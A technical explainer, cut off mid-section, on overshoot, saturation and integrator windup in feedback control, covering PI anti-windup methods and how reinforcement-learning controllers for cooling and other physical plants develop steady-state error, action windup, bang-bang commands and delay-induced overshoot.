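# Overshoot, windup and saturation when learned controllers run physical systems

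## Feedback loops, actuator limits and learned controllers

A feedback controller measures a quantity in a physical system, compares it with a target, and adjusts equipment to bring the quantity closer to the target. Thermostats, cruise controls and the valve loops of chemical plants work this way. For most of the past century, engineers wrote the rule for these adjustments by hand and tuned a few numbers in it. A learned controller gets its rule, or the model behind the rule, from data or trial and error. Engineers now use learned controllers in cooling plants and some industrial processes, and are developing them for power grids.

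A learned controller faces the same physical constraints as any other controller. A valve can open only so far, a fan needs time to speed up, and a room responds slowly. These constraints lead to three problems that control engineers have long known. Overshoot occurs when the measured quantity runs past its target. Saturation occurs when the equipment reaches its limit and stops following the controller. Windup can occur during saturation, when the controller keeps accumulating a correction that the equipment cannot deliver.

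### The parts of the loop

In a hotel's cooling system, an air-handling unit blows air across a coil of chilled water, and a valve sets how much water flows through the coil. A sensor reads the temperature of the air returning from the rooms, which is the measurement. The temperature the operator has chosen is the setpoint, and the difference between the two is the error. The controller uses the error to compute a command, such as "60 percent open". The valve is the actuator, the device that carries out the command. The air, coil and rooms together are the process. Guests, sunshine and open doors also change the temperature, and engineers call these disturbances. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) notes that building management systems normally drive such a valve with a proportional-integral (PI) controller tuned once, at commissioning, and proposes a learned replacement.

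Cold water entering the coil takes time to affect the sensor reading. Part of this delay is dead time, during which the reading does not change, and part is lag, during which it gradually approaches its new value. The standard textbook model of a process has one number for each, plus a gain that relates the final change in the measurement to the change in the command. Delay is a common cause of overshoot because the controller is correcting an out-of-date error, so it reduces its command too late.

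*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) measures overshoot as the highest measured value minus the setpoint, divided by the setpoint. This works for a step that starts from zero. For a room that has to cool from 28 °C to 22 °C, it is more sensible to divide by the size of the step, 6 °C, so a dip to 21.4 °C is an overshoot of 10 percent.

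An actuator can saturate in position or in speed. A valve at 100 percent is saturated in position, so a command of 150 percent has the same effect as a command of 100 percent. A valve whose motor takes two minutes to open it fully is saturated in speed whenever the command changes faster than the motor can move the valve. In both cases the executed action differs from the command, and a controller with access only to its own command cannot detect the difference.

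### The PI law

The PI controller and its relative the PID controller, which also reacts to the error's rate of change, are the baseline for everything that follows. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, of which 97 percent used the PID algorithm. In the step-by-step form that a computer runs, with r for the setpoint and y for the measurement, the PI law is:

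e[k] = r − y[k]

I[k] = I[k−1] + Ki e[k]

v[k] = Kp e[k] + I[k]

Here k counts the steps, e is the error, I is the stored correction, and v is the command before any limit applies. The gain Kp sets the reaction to the present error and Ki the reaction to its accumulated sum. (For a cooling valve the sign of the error flips, since a room that is too warm needs more opening.) The actuator then applies the saturation function:

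u[k] = sat(v[k]), where sat(v) = umin if v < umin, v if umin ≤ v ≤ umax, and umax if v > umax

The controller stores past error because the proportional term alone gives a command of zero when the error is zero. With only that term, a process that needs a steady push settles at some distance from its setpoint, where the remaining error, called the steady-state error, produces the push. For a unit step this error equals 1/(1 + Kp K), where K is the gain of the process. With Kp = 2 and K = 1, the error settles at a third of the setpoint, so a setpoint of 0.8 gives a measurement of about 0.53. A higher Kp reduces the error, but on most real processes it also makes the loop oscillate.

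The stored term, I, removes the steady-state error. Once the loop has settled, the command and the error are both constant. If the error were not zero, I would grow or shrink at every step and the command would change, so the error must be zero. Åström and Murray stress that this proof does not require the process to be linear. It does require that the loop can settle with the PI law still in force, and saturation can break that condition. In windup, the actuator is at its limit, the error persists, and I keeps growing without affecting the process. When the error finally changes sign, the excess in I has to shrink before the command comes back into range.

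Their example shows that a disturbance can cause windup even when the setpoint doesn't change. A car on cruise control meets a six-degree hill, the throttle goes to its limit, and the speed drops. Twenty seconds later the car is back at the set speed, but the integral term has grown so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and takes about another fifteen seconds to settle.

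### A worked example

The following process is small enough to check in a spreadsheet:

y[k+1] = 0.9 y[k] + 0.1 u[k], with u between 0 and 1

In cooling terms, y is the cooling achieved as a fraction of what a fully open valve would eventually deliver. If a fully open valve would eventually bring the room 10 °C below its uncooled temperature, y = 0.8 means the room is 8 °C below that temperature. The process starts at y = 0, the setpoint is 0.8, and the gains are Kp = 2 and Ki = 0.5 per step.

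At the first step the error is 0.8, so v = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, twice the valve's maximum. The valve opens fully and y follows the curve 1 − 0.9^k, first exceeding 0.8 at step 16. By then the stored term I has reached about 2.47 and the computed command is 2.44, although holding the process at 0.8 takes a command of only 0.8. Each step then subtracts only a little from I because the error is small, so the valve stays fully open for nineteen steps, from 16 to 34, with the room already too cold. The measurement peaks at 0.975, an overshoot of 21.9 percent. In the hotel that is 1.75 °C too cold. If one step were five minutes, the valve would stay fully open for about an hour and a half after the room reached its setpoint.

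Some of this overshoot comes from tuning rather than windup. The same gains would still overshoot by 11 percent if the valve could open to 200 percent. The valve's actual limit roughly doubles that overshoot and more than doubles the settling time.

An unreachable setpoint causes worse windup. In the same example, the fully open valve cannot meet a setpoint of r = 1.2. If r stays there for a hundred steps, the process sits at 1, the error sits at 0.2, and I climbs to about 15. When the setpoint then returns to 0.8, the valve stays fully open for roughly another 135 steps. A hot afternoon with an undersized chiller produces this pattern, which can be easy to miss in commissioning because a wound-up controller and a sound one both hold the valve fully open during the hot spell.

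### Conditional integration and back-calculation

Conditional integration stops the accumulation when it would do harm. Before each update the controller computes what the command would be with the new increment included. If that command lies beyond a limit and the increment pushes it further beyond, the controller keeps the old value:

I[k] = I[k−1] if (v′ > umax and e[k] > 0) or (v′ < umin and e[k] < 0); otherwise I[k] = I[k−1] + Ki e[k]

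where v′ = Kp e[k] + I[k−1] + Ki e[k]. The command then uses whichever I survived the test. The check on the error's sign allows increments that bring the command back into range. A simpler version, which Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, include in their comparison of methods, freezes the stored term whenever the previous command hit a limit, whichever way the error points.

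Back-calculation lets the accumulation go on but drains it. The controller compares its command with what the actuator did, and feeds the difference back:

I[k] = I[k−1] + Ki e[k] + (u[k−1] − v[k−1]) / Tt

While the actuator follows the command, the last term is zero and the law is ordinary PI. When the command exceeds the upper limit, the term is negative and pulls I down. The tracking time Tt, measured here in steps, determines how quickly this happens. A common rule of thumb is to set Tt equal to the integral time Kp/Ki, which is 4 steps in the example.

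| Controller | First step above setpoint | Steps at the limit from then on | Overshoot | Within 2% of setpoint from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI, no actuator limit | 7 | none | 11.0% | 21 |
| PI with limit, no anti-windup | 16 | 19 | 21.9% | 47 |
| PI with limit, conditional integration | 20 | 0 | 1.2% | 18 |
| PI with limit, back-calculation (Tt = 4) | 16 | 0 | 3.4% | 26 |

Conditional integration cuts the overshoot from 21.9 to 1.2 percent without changing the gains, but the system approaches the setpoint more gradually because the valve leaves its limit after four steps. Back-calculation holds the valve open for fourteen steps, and the system crosses the setpoint as early as it does with the unprotected controller and overshoots a little.

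These results depend on the order of operations, which specifications rarely state. The figures above come from updating I before computing the command, as Caparroz and colleagues do. The sample program in Åström and Murray's book sends the command first and updates I afterwards, which shortens the delay between reading and acting. With that order, the unprotected controller stays at the limit for 20 steps past the setpoint and overshoots by 22.2 percent. Conditional integration reduces the overshoot to 3.5 percent, compared with 1.2 percent when I is updated first.

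Which remedy is better depends on the job. Caparroz and colleagues simulated about six variants on first-order processes with dead time and scored each by its accumulated absolute error. For setpoint changes on a process with little dead time and an aggressive controller, back-calculation with the rule-of-thumb tracking time did best, and resetting the stored term instantly produced up to 65 percent more error. When the dead time was as long as the time constant, instant resetting did better, by at most 7 percent. For passing disturbances, the best tracking time was always shorter than the rule of thumb. The choice mattered most when the setpoint was unreachable, where a wrong choice could be up to fifteen times worse than the best one. These are simulations of PI loops on idealized processes, so the percentages will not carry over to a given chiller. It is probably best to test the remedy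 on the situation that saturates the plant most often, which in cooling is likely to be a heat load rather than a setpoint change.

Filters, feedforward paths and state estimators, like integrators, keep internal values that depend on past commands, and Caparroz and colleagues point out that these values can also become inconsistent with the saturated signal. For a controller with a state estimator, Åström and Murray recommend a more general form of the same remedy, which is to give the estimator the saturated command instead of the requested one. The principle applies to any controller with memory, which can include a trained policy.

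### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a control rule by scoring its results. At each step the learning program receives a state, which is the set of measurements and any history it has been given, and picks an action, which is the command. The process moves on, and the program receives a reward, a single number that expresses how good the outcome was. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. That expected sum, starting from state s and following the policy π, is the value function:

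V(s) = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … )

where r₀, r₁ and so on are now rewards, not setpoints. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for the case in which the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. It answers the question that training needs answered: would a different command have been better here? Many methods train two functions side by side, an actor (the policy) and a critic (an estimate of Q), and move the actor in the direction that the critic scores higher. Control engineers often write the same problem with costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize.

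In the hotel valve system of Ali and colleagues, the state has 21 entries, including temperatures, humidity, valve position, recent actions, weather and time of day. Every five minutes, the policy sets the valve position between 0 and 100 percent. The reward penalizes discomfort, energy use above a threshold, valve movement and valve opening. With γ = 0.98, a reward four hours away still counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The designers gave no bonus for using less energy than the threshold, because a closed valve would then have earned reward while the rooms heated up. The discomfort term is zero for any error under half a degree, which is reasonable for hotel guests, but it therefore does not penalize a lasting error of 0.4 °C.

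A PI controller is a very small policy. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, wrote a PID controller with back-calculation as a network with four trainable weights: the three PID gains and the anti-windup gain. Its state holds the error, the accumulated error, the rate of change, and the accumulated difference between executed and requested commands. Training then improved the gains by trial and error in simulation, using a critic network. Any learned controller learns little about actuator limits if training seldom reaches them. Here, the anti-windup gain had no effect on the command while the actuator stayed within its limits, so training could not change it. The experimenters therefore had to force saturation. In most training runs they moved the setpoint from 1 to about 1.5 and back, but in about a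 tenth of the runs they moved it to 3 instead, a step four times as large.

Few operators will let an untrained policy experiment on a working plant, so it has to learn from a simulator or from the plant's own logs. Ali and colleagues first trained a policy in a simulator that predicted each next reading from the seven most similar moments in the building's records. In those records, open valves go together with hot rooms because the old controller opened the valve when the room was hot. On some units the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect, and a policy trained on such a simulator can learn that opening the valve does not cool. The second version dropped the simulator and learns every night from recorded transitions, each stored with the command that the valve executed. These transitions reflect the real effects of the commands but cover only what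 the previous controller happened to do, so the training penalizes departures from the policy already in place. Both versions have run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs their advice but never sends it to the valve, so their effect on comfort and energy use in a real building is still unknown.

Model-predictive control uses a model of the process to choose commands. At every step, the controller searches for the sequence of commands with the best predicted outcome over some horizon, carries out the first command, and starts again from the next measurement. The model may come from physics or from data. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes a learned version for the fans and water valves that cool a server floor. The system fitted a linear model during a period of cautious random exploration, with little or no prior knowledge of the building, and then re-optimized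 its commands at each step.

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. Reinforcement learning does its heavy computing in advance, and the trained policy responds almost instantly, but it handles constraints poorly and can fail in conditions outside its training data. Model-predictive control computes while the plant runs and needs a model that suits the optimizer, but its optimization problem includes the actuator limits directly. A plan for the example process would never contain a command of 2.0, because the search covers only commands between 0 and 1.

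Even when a controller re-plans at every step, the measurement can settle off its setpoint if the learned model has the wrong gain, because the controller then plans toward the wrong command. Reinforcement learning can leave the same lasting error for a different reason. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, observe that its standard formulations do not inherently provide tracking without such an error. A reward can penalize the error, but a policy that maps only the present measurements to a command has no stored term that grows until the error is gone.

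## How the three faults arise in a learned policy

A policy without memory cannot wind up while it runs, because it accumulates nothing. Adding memory can remove its steady-state error but also makes windup possible. Learned policies also have two problems of their own. Training can push a policy's output far beyond the actuator limit and leave it there. Many policies also switch their actuators between limits when a moderate command would be enough.

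Several of these faults look the same from the plant floor, where the only visible sign is a fully open valve. To tell them apart, an engineer needs a log of the setpoint, the measurement, the executed command and the policy's raw output (the number the network produces before any limit applies). If the policy has memory, the log should also include the contents of that memory.

| Fault | What the log shows | Usual cause |
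|---|---|---|
| Steady-state error | Measurement and command both steady, command inside its limits, error not zero | A policy without memory on a process that differs from the simulator |
| Windup in operation | Command stays at the limit after the error has changed sign | Memory that kept accumulating during saturation |
| Action windup | Raw output far beyond the limit, with hardly any variation in the executed command during training | Training in which all commands beyond the limit earn the same reward |
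| Bang-bang commands | Command jumps between its limits while the error is small | A reward that puts no price on effort or movement |
| Overshoot | Measurement passes the setpoint and the command reverses late | Delay missing from training, a short horizon, or a reward that ignores the transient |

### Steady-state error

Take the cooling process from the worked example, whose gain is 1, and suppose that training in a simulator of it produced this policy:

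u = r + 2(r − y)

The first term is the command that holds the simulated process at the setpoint, and the second speeds up the approach. In the simulator, the policy settles exactly on target. If dirt on the coil reduces the gain g of the real process to 0.8, the loop settles where y = g(r + 2(r − y)), which leaves an error of r(1 − g)/(1 + 2g). For a setpoint of 0.8 that is 0.062, so the hotel room stays about 0.6 °C too warm for as long as the coil is dirty. A neural network computes a more complicated function, but if its only inputs are the present setpoint and measurement, its command stays constant while they do.

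An offset can remain even when the simulator is accurate. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) attributes it to the policy being an approximation and to training stopping after a finite time, and adds that reward design alone does not solve the problem. The common squared-error reward makes the offset worse because it barely penalizes small errors. In the example, the penalty per step for the offset of 0.062 is about 170 times smaller than for the initial error of 0.8, so removing the offset adds little reward during training. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) addresses this by adding an integral term to the reward.

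A simulation study of a fusion device shows how large the effect can be. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that sees only the plasma's vertical position and sets the voltage of a control coil. They trained it on a model of one discharge (a single pulse of the machine) and tested it on a model of another. They scored controllers by absolute error weighted by time, so late errors count most and lower scores are better. The policy scored 14.14, while the PID controller normally used scored 6.67. With an added integral term, the policy scored 3.06. A model-based controller without integral action scored 96.07 and never stayed within 5 mm of the target for the required 20 milliseconds.

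These scores partly reflect lag behind the reference, which ramped up and down during the test. The policy without integral action had the shortest settling time, 10 milliseconds against 77 for the PID controller, so an acceptance test based on settling time alone would have ranked it first.

Giving the network the accumulated error as an input does not always remove a steady offset. The policy in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) had such inputs and used them successfully in the simulator, but in flight the drone held a consistent offset from its commanded angles. The experimenters tried a pure integrator, slower forgetting, separately learned integral gains, reshaped rewards and training with disturbances. Some of these reduced the offset, but none removed it. They tentatively suggest that errors were larger in the air than in the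 simulator and pushed the network's activation functions into their flat regions, where the accumulated error had little effect.

The drone still completed its route because the outer guidance loop shifted the commanded angles to compensate. A supervisory layer in a building can hide an offset in the same way, but the offset can still be found in the inner loop's own error. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that whether the offset matters depends on the task.

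### Windup in operation

Windup occurs only when saturation has changed an internal value that takes time to change back. The policy u = r + 2(r − y) has no such value. When the setpoint returns from 1.2 to 0.8 with y = 1, the policy computes 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and begins closing the valve immediately, whereas the PI controller took about 135 steps to do so.

An accumulated-error input changes that. During the hundred steps at the unreachable setpoint, the sum of the errors reaches about 30, whereas an ordinary step to 0.8 takes it to about 5. A PI controller's response to a sum of 30 is harmful but predictable. A network that was not trained on such values has to extrapolate, and its command may stay at the limit, drop too far or stop responding to the sum. Weber and colleagues therefore include back-calculation in the integrator they attach to their policy.

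Buildings create the conditions for this kind of windup every day. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative schedule with a heating setpoint of 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (about 15.6 °C) overnight. After a cold night, the room can be more than 5 °C below the morning setpoint, which is enough to keep a heating valve fully open for a long time while the error accumulates.

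A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next, can wind up without any explicit integrator. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes this state as accumulating information over time, and studies policies that update it by an affine rule, meaning a multiple of the old state plus a function of the new input. In one dimension such a memory might follow

h[k] = a h[k−1] + e[k]

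With a = 1 this is an integrator, and a constant error of 0.2 raises h by 20 over a hundred steps. With a = 0.9, h levels off at 2 and then halves about every seven steps once the error is gone. How badly a recurrent policy winds up should therefore depend on how quickly its hidden state decays. Training determines that rate, and it cannot be read off the architecture. This is an inference from the form of the network, worth testing by holding the actuator at its limit and watching the hidden state.

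The controller also has memory when the policy outputs a change in the command instead of the command itself, because the software keeps a running total of the changes. Suppose a policy adds 0.05 per step while the valve is already fully open at a command of 1. After 40 steps the stored command is 3.0, and at the same rate it takes another 40 steps to come back to 1. If the software stores the executed command instead, the total never goes above 1.

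Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, argue that learned policies cope with saturation without explicit anti-windup. They tested four learned controllers and a linear-quadratic controller with integral action on steering a simulated underwater vehicle. When the turn was large enough to strain the rudder, the linear-quadratic controller wound up and oscillated without bound. All four learned controllers converged, but each kept a small offset, and their overshoot rose from 4–10 percent in the normal test to 20–58 percent.

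The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The classical controller seems to have had no anti-windup, which any competent installer would include. The test also added unmodelled dynamics, a disturbance and noise, so saturation was only one of several difficulties. Only one of the four learned controllers reached the rudder's position limit of 20. Two others had peak commands of 8.6 and 12.5, so they largely avoided position saturation by commanding less.

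### Action windup in training

A policy without any memory can still wind up while it is being trained. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, call this action windup. It affects policies that explore by sampling each command from a bell curve:

a = μ(s) + σ(s) z

Here μ is the mean that the network outputs in state s, σ is the spread, and z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The actuator clips a to the range from −1 to 1. Training moves μ toward the sampled commands that earned higher returns. In the simplest version of the method, each sample moves μ in proportion to its return times (a − μ)/σ².

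Suppose the best command in some state is the upper limit, 1. While the policy's mean μ is below 1, the higher samples earn more reward and pull it up. When μ reaches 1, half of the samples lie above the limit, and the actuator executes all of them as exactly 1. The other half fall short and earn less, so μ keeps rising. Once μ is far above the limit, nearly every sample produces the same executed command and the same reward, so the upward and downward pulls cancel on average and nothing brings μ back.

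With a mean of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 1, only the 0.6 percent or so of samples that fall at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean land inside the limit. Williams and colleagues collected 24,576 steps for each round of training, so if every step were in such a state, about 150 would use a command other than the limit. If the mean drifts to 2, a sample lands inside the limit only about once in 140 rounds, and exploration has in effect stopped. If full deflection later becomes the wrong command in that state because the rest of the policy has improved, the training data will contain almost no evidence of it.

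Their remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = −(usual objective) + c × average of max(|μ| − 1, 0)²

The penalty is zero while the mean is within the limits and grows smoothly outside them. Its weight c adapts at every training step. If the average penalty is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, c doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, c halves. Since this rule needs a target above zero, the working version starts the penalty at 0.9 instead of 1 and sets the target to 0.1², or 0.01. A mean exactly at the limit then meets the target. A mean of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.36, so c doubles at each step until the mean comes back. This resembles back-calculation, except that the penalty shapes the network only during training, while back-calculation runs in the controller for as long as the plant operates.

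Williams and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated space shuttle re-entry in which the policy had to glide as far in latitude as possible and finish within set tolerances. They compared two otherwise identical set-ups:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude reached from the nominal start | 29.96° | 24.72° |
| Average return over 1,000 varied starts | 34.67 | 28.65 |
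| Missed final conditions, out of 1,000 | 0 | 7 |

Without the penalty, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the trajectory during training and never came back. The comparison appears to rest on one training run with the penalty and one without, and reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The drift is better evidence for the mechanism than the difference in latitude.

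Williams and colleagues cite earlier work showing that using the clipped command instead of the sampled one in the training calculation biases the estimate of which way to move the policy. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a remedy similar to theirs for controllers whose commands are clipped to rule-based bounds. It keeps the clipping and penalizes the gap between the policy's command and the command the process received.

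### Why squashing the command does not cure the drift

Many policies pass their output through the function tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. This keeps the command within the limit, but Williams and colleagues point out that it moves the problem to the function's input, which can still grow without bound.

The gradient that trains the network is multiplied by the slope of tanh, which is 1 − tanh²(x) for an input x. At x = 0 the slope is 1. At x = 3 the command is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01, so the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size. At x = 5 the command is only slightly higher, at 0.9999, but the slope is another fifty times smaller. If the reward favors the limit, training can keep pushing x further from zero for a very long time, because tanh never reaches 1. If the reward later favors a moderate command, the small slope makes x slow to return.

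Trained policies spend time in this flat region, but how much varies widely. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used method, and found that 46.4 percent of its samples lay where the slope was below 0.05. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often the commands of simulated robots exceeded 95 percent of the limit. On one task, steering a humanoid through a maze, changing the training method raised the share from 0.7 percent to 92.3 percent.

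A flight-control study, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), names two main causes: a learning rate so large that a few updates carry the network into the flat region, and the lack of any term that favors smooth commands. It describes the resulting policy as staying aggressive even as the tracking error shrinks. In a log, this appears as large raw outputs next to small errors.

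*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) provides good evidence against blaming the slope alone. Shamass trained soft actor-critic on a cart that had to stop near a target as fast as possible, a task whose best commands are always at the limits. The standard method averaged 31.6 steps, against about 30.3 for the ideal controller, so the small slope had not kept it from the limits. When Shamass added a term that bypassed the slope, the policy stayed at the limit for 99 percent of steps but reached the target from only 2 percent of the starting points, because it never learned when to reverse. The standard version probably behaved well because soft actor-critic also rewards randomness in the commands, which pushes the input of tanh back toward the middle.

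Developers disagree about whether to keep tanh. *FastDSAC* (2026) drops it because of its vanishing slope and confines the mean to a fixed range. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps it because, for one of its policy types, unsquashed commands hit the hard limits so often that training frequently failed. Whichever approach a supplier has chosen, the check is to plot the raw values before tanh or clipping. With tanh, if these values stay beyond 3 across whole regions of operation, further training will have trouble changing the policy there.

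### Saturation by preference

Some policies go to the limits because the reward makes the limits optimal. Control engineers call a command that switches between its two extremes bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain its appearance with a result from optimal control theory. Assume that the command a enters the process linearly, as force does in the motion of a cart. At each moment the best command is then the one that maximizes

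q a − c(a)

where q is the future benefit of one more unit of command and c(a) is the cost of issuing it. The answer depends on the form of the cost:

- With no cost, the best command is +1 when q is positive and −1 when q is negative.
- With a cost of |a|, it is 0 while q lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
- With a cost of a², it is q/2, cut off at the limits.

A moderate command is optimal only if the penalty on it rises more steeply as the command grows. Many benchmark tasks have no such penalty. A reward that penalizes energy in proportion to valve opening favors a valve that is either shut or fully open. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a reward based on real fan power favors running the fan steadily at part load.

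To test how far this explains trained policies, Seyde and colleagues took four learning methods and replaced the usual bell curve over commands with a choice between the two extremes. The restricted policies did about as well as the originals on most of the simulated robot tasks. On several tasks, including walking and running, the original policies had also converged to mostly extreme commands. The restricted policies did worse where the reward penalized effort, as when they had to keep a pole balanced after swinging it up. They were no less robust to noisy or delayed sensors, possibly because the mass of a robot smooths out the switching. Engineers therefore need to check for a bang-bang policy with a histogram of its commands rather than rely on benchmark scores.

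In the cooling example, such a policy can only set the valve to 0 or 1, so to hold the process at 0.8 it has to open the valve for four steps out of five. The measurement then swings between 0.756 and 0.840, which in the hotel is about 0.4 °C either side of the setpoint. At five minutes per step, the valve makes about 115 full strokes a day. The discomfort term of Ali and colleagues has a half-degree tolerance, so it would not penalize these swings. Only their separate penalty on valve movement would count against the policy.

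Wear is the main practical objection to bang-bang control. The drone experimenters note that a bang-bang strategy may be optimal in the simulator, but that the high currents from constant switching wear out the servos. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the experimenters had to filter the policy's commands to protect their laboratory cart from damage. Penalizing effort in the reward can keep a policy from learning the task. When rewards were rare and commands were heavily penalized, the ordinary policies of Seyde and colleagues learned to save effort and never found the task's reward.

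Bang-bang control is right when only speed matters and switching does little harm, or when the equipment can only be on or off. Otherwise, it usually means that the reward doesn't account for some harm that this kind of control does to the plant.

### Overshoot

Learned policies often overshoot because they were trained without the plant's delay. Standard methods assume that the policy receives the current state and that its command takes effect at once. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that real systems take time to transmit measurements, compute the command, and send and execute it. If a command takes τ steps to act, the next state depends on the command from τ steps ago (*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, 2026), so the current measurement alone is not enough to predict it. For example, a policy that receives only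 the current temperature will keep commanding more cooling even when earlier commands that have yet to take effect will supply enough.

The policy u = r + 2(r − y) illustrates this on the example process with a clean coil, starting from zero with a setpoint of 0.8. Without delay it does not overshoot. With a delay of five steps it overshoots by 6.6 percent, and with ten steps it overshoots by 13.5 percent and then oscillates for a long time. With eleven steps it never settles, although the same policy would still pass every test in its original simulator.

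This fault appeared in the drone project's early flights. The aircraft oscillated so badly that the team had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it flying, although the simulator had shown no oscillation. They first suspected that the simulator overstated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the damping in pitch by a factor of ten helped only somewhat. Then they took a policy trained with a delay of 10 milliseconds and ran it in the simulator with longer delays, which reproduced the oscillation. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds, a deliberate overestimate, almost eliminated the oscillation in flight. Other teams can easily repeat the delay test by running a trained policy in its own simulator, raising the delay, and checking whether the plant's oscillation appears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) instead handles constant delays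 by training the policy without delay and adding a predictor when it goes into service.

A short horizon can have a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error that appears 20 steps after the command that caused it counts 12 percent as much as an equal error now. With 0.99 it counts 82 percent as much. On a slow process, the lower factor favors a fast approach because most of the penalty for overshooting comes too late to count for much. The horizon therefore has to be long compared with the dead time and lag of the process, measured in control steps. Halving the control interval without adjusting the discount factor halves the horizon in real time.

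Finally, the usual rewards do not specify the shape of the response. Agyei and colleagues trained four methods with the same quadratic reward on a model of a chemical reactor whose output first moves in the wrong direction. Overshoot ranged from zero to 34.5 percent. The methods with the least and most overshoot had the same integrated squared error, 1.2, because one approached the target slowly and the other reached it early but went past it. The method with the most overshoot could also tolerate only about 0.7 seconds of added delay before becoming unstable, compared with 1.6 seconds for the method with no overshoot.

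Simulated overshoot also poorly predicts how controllers will rank on real equipment. When Agyei and colleagues flew a small quadrotor, the linear-quadratic controller had the lowest overshoot in simulation (17 percent) but the highest in flight (30 percent). The policy with the highest overshoot in simulation, 49.9 percent, overshot by 24.4 percent in flight.

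## Choosing what the controller commands and adding integral action

A learned policy can set a valve's position, choose the setpoint that a conventional loop holds, or adjust the gains of a PID controller. This choice determines which part of the system stores past error, and therefore which part can wind up. In a cooling plant whose PI loops already work, letting the policy choose setpoints is probably best, provided that it receives a signal from the loops when their valves reach a limit.

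| Policy output | What happens when the valve is fully open | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator position | A policy without memory recovers as soon as the error changes sign | One policy can coordinate several actuators | The policy has to do all the tracking, at the speed of the fastest disturbance |
| Setpoint of an inner loop | The setpoint can drift to values that the valve cannot reach | The inner loop removes steady-state error and handles fast disturbances | The policy can correct only as fast as the inner loop follows |
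| PID gains | The PID controller's own anti-windup deals with it | Engineers can read and check the gains | The result is still a PID controller, and bad gains can destabilize it |

### Driving the actuators directly

A policy that sets valve and fan positions itself can trade one against the other, which separate PI loops do not do. Its network can also be built so that its commands always stay within the actuators' limits. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) describes a network modelled on a PID controller, with its output passed through tanh. In a test of about a minute, an ordinary PID controller spent 14.5 percent of the time at its limits. The network never reached them, so a stability proof that assumes no saturation held throughout. A bounded command can still change faster than the actuator can move.

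The policy has to do more in the direct design than in the other two. It must remove steady-state error on its own, and if it fails, nothing controls the valve until a fallback takes over. The direct design is also more vulnerable to dynamics missing from the policy's inputs, such as valve motor lag.

Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exposure on a simulated servo with a main time constant of 1 and a second, smaller lag that the controllers did not account for. They compared a controller from model-free reinforcement learning, which estimates a Q-function directly from data, with one derived from a model fitted to the data. They made each controller as fast as the same stability margins allowed and recorded its rise time, the time the output takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final value.

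| Ignored lag | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |

A lag of one percent of the main time constant made the model-free controller more than ten times slower. Low-pass filtering the measurements and commands reduced this sensitivity considerably. Both controllers were linear, so the results may not carry over to neural policies, but they are a good reason to include actuator lag in any training simulator.

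### Setting the setpoints of conventional loops

In the setpoint design, the existing PI loop keeps moving the valve, and the policy adjusts the loop's setpoint every few minutes. If the policy's computer stops, the loop keeps using the last setpoint, which makes this design easier to approve.

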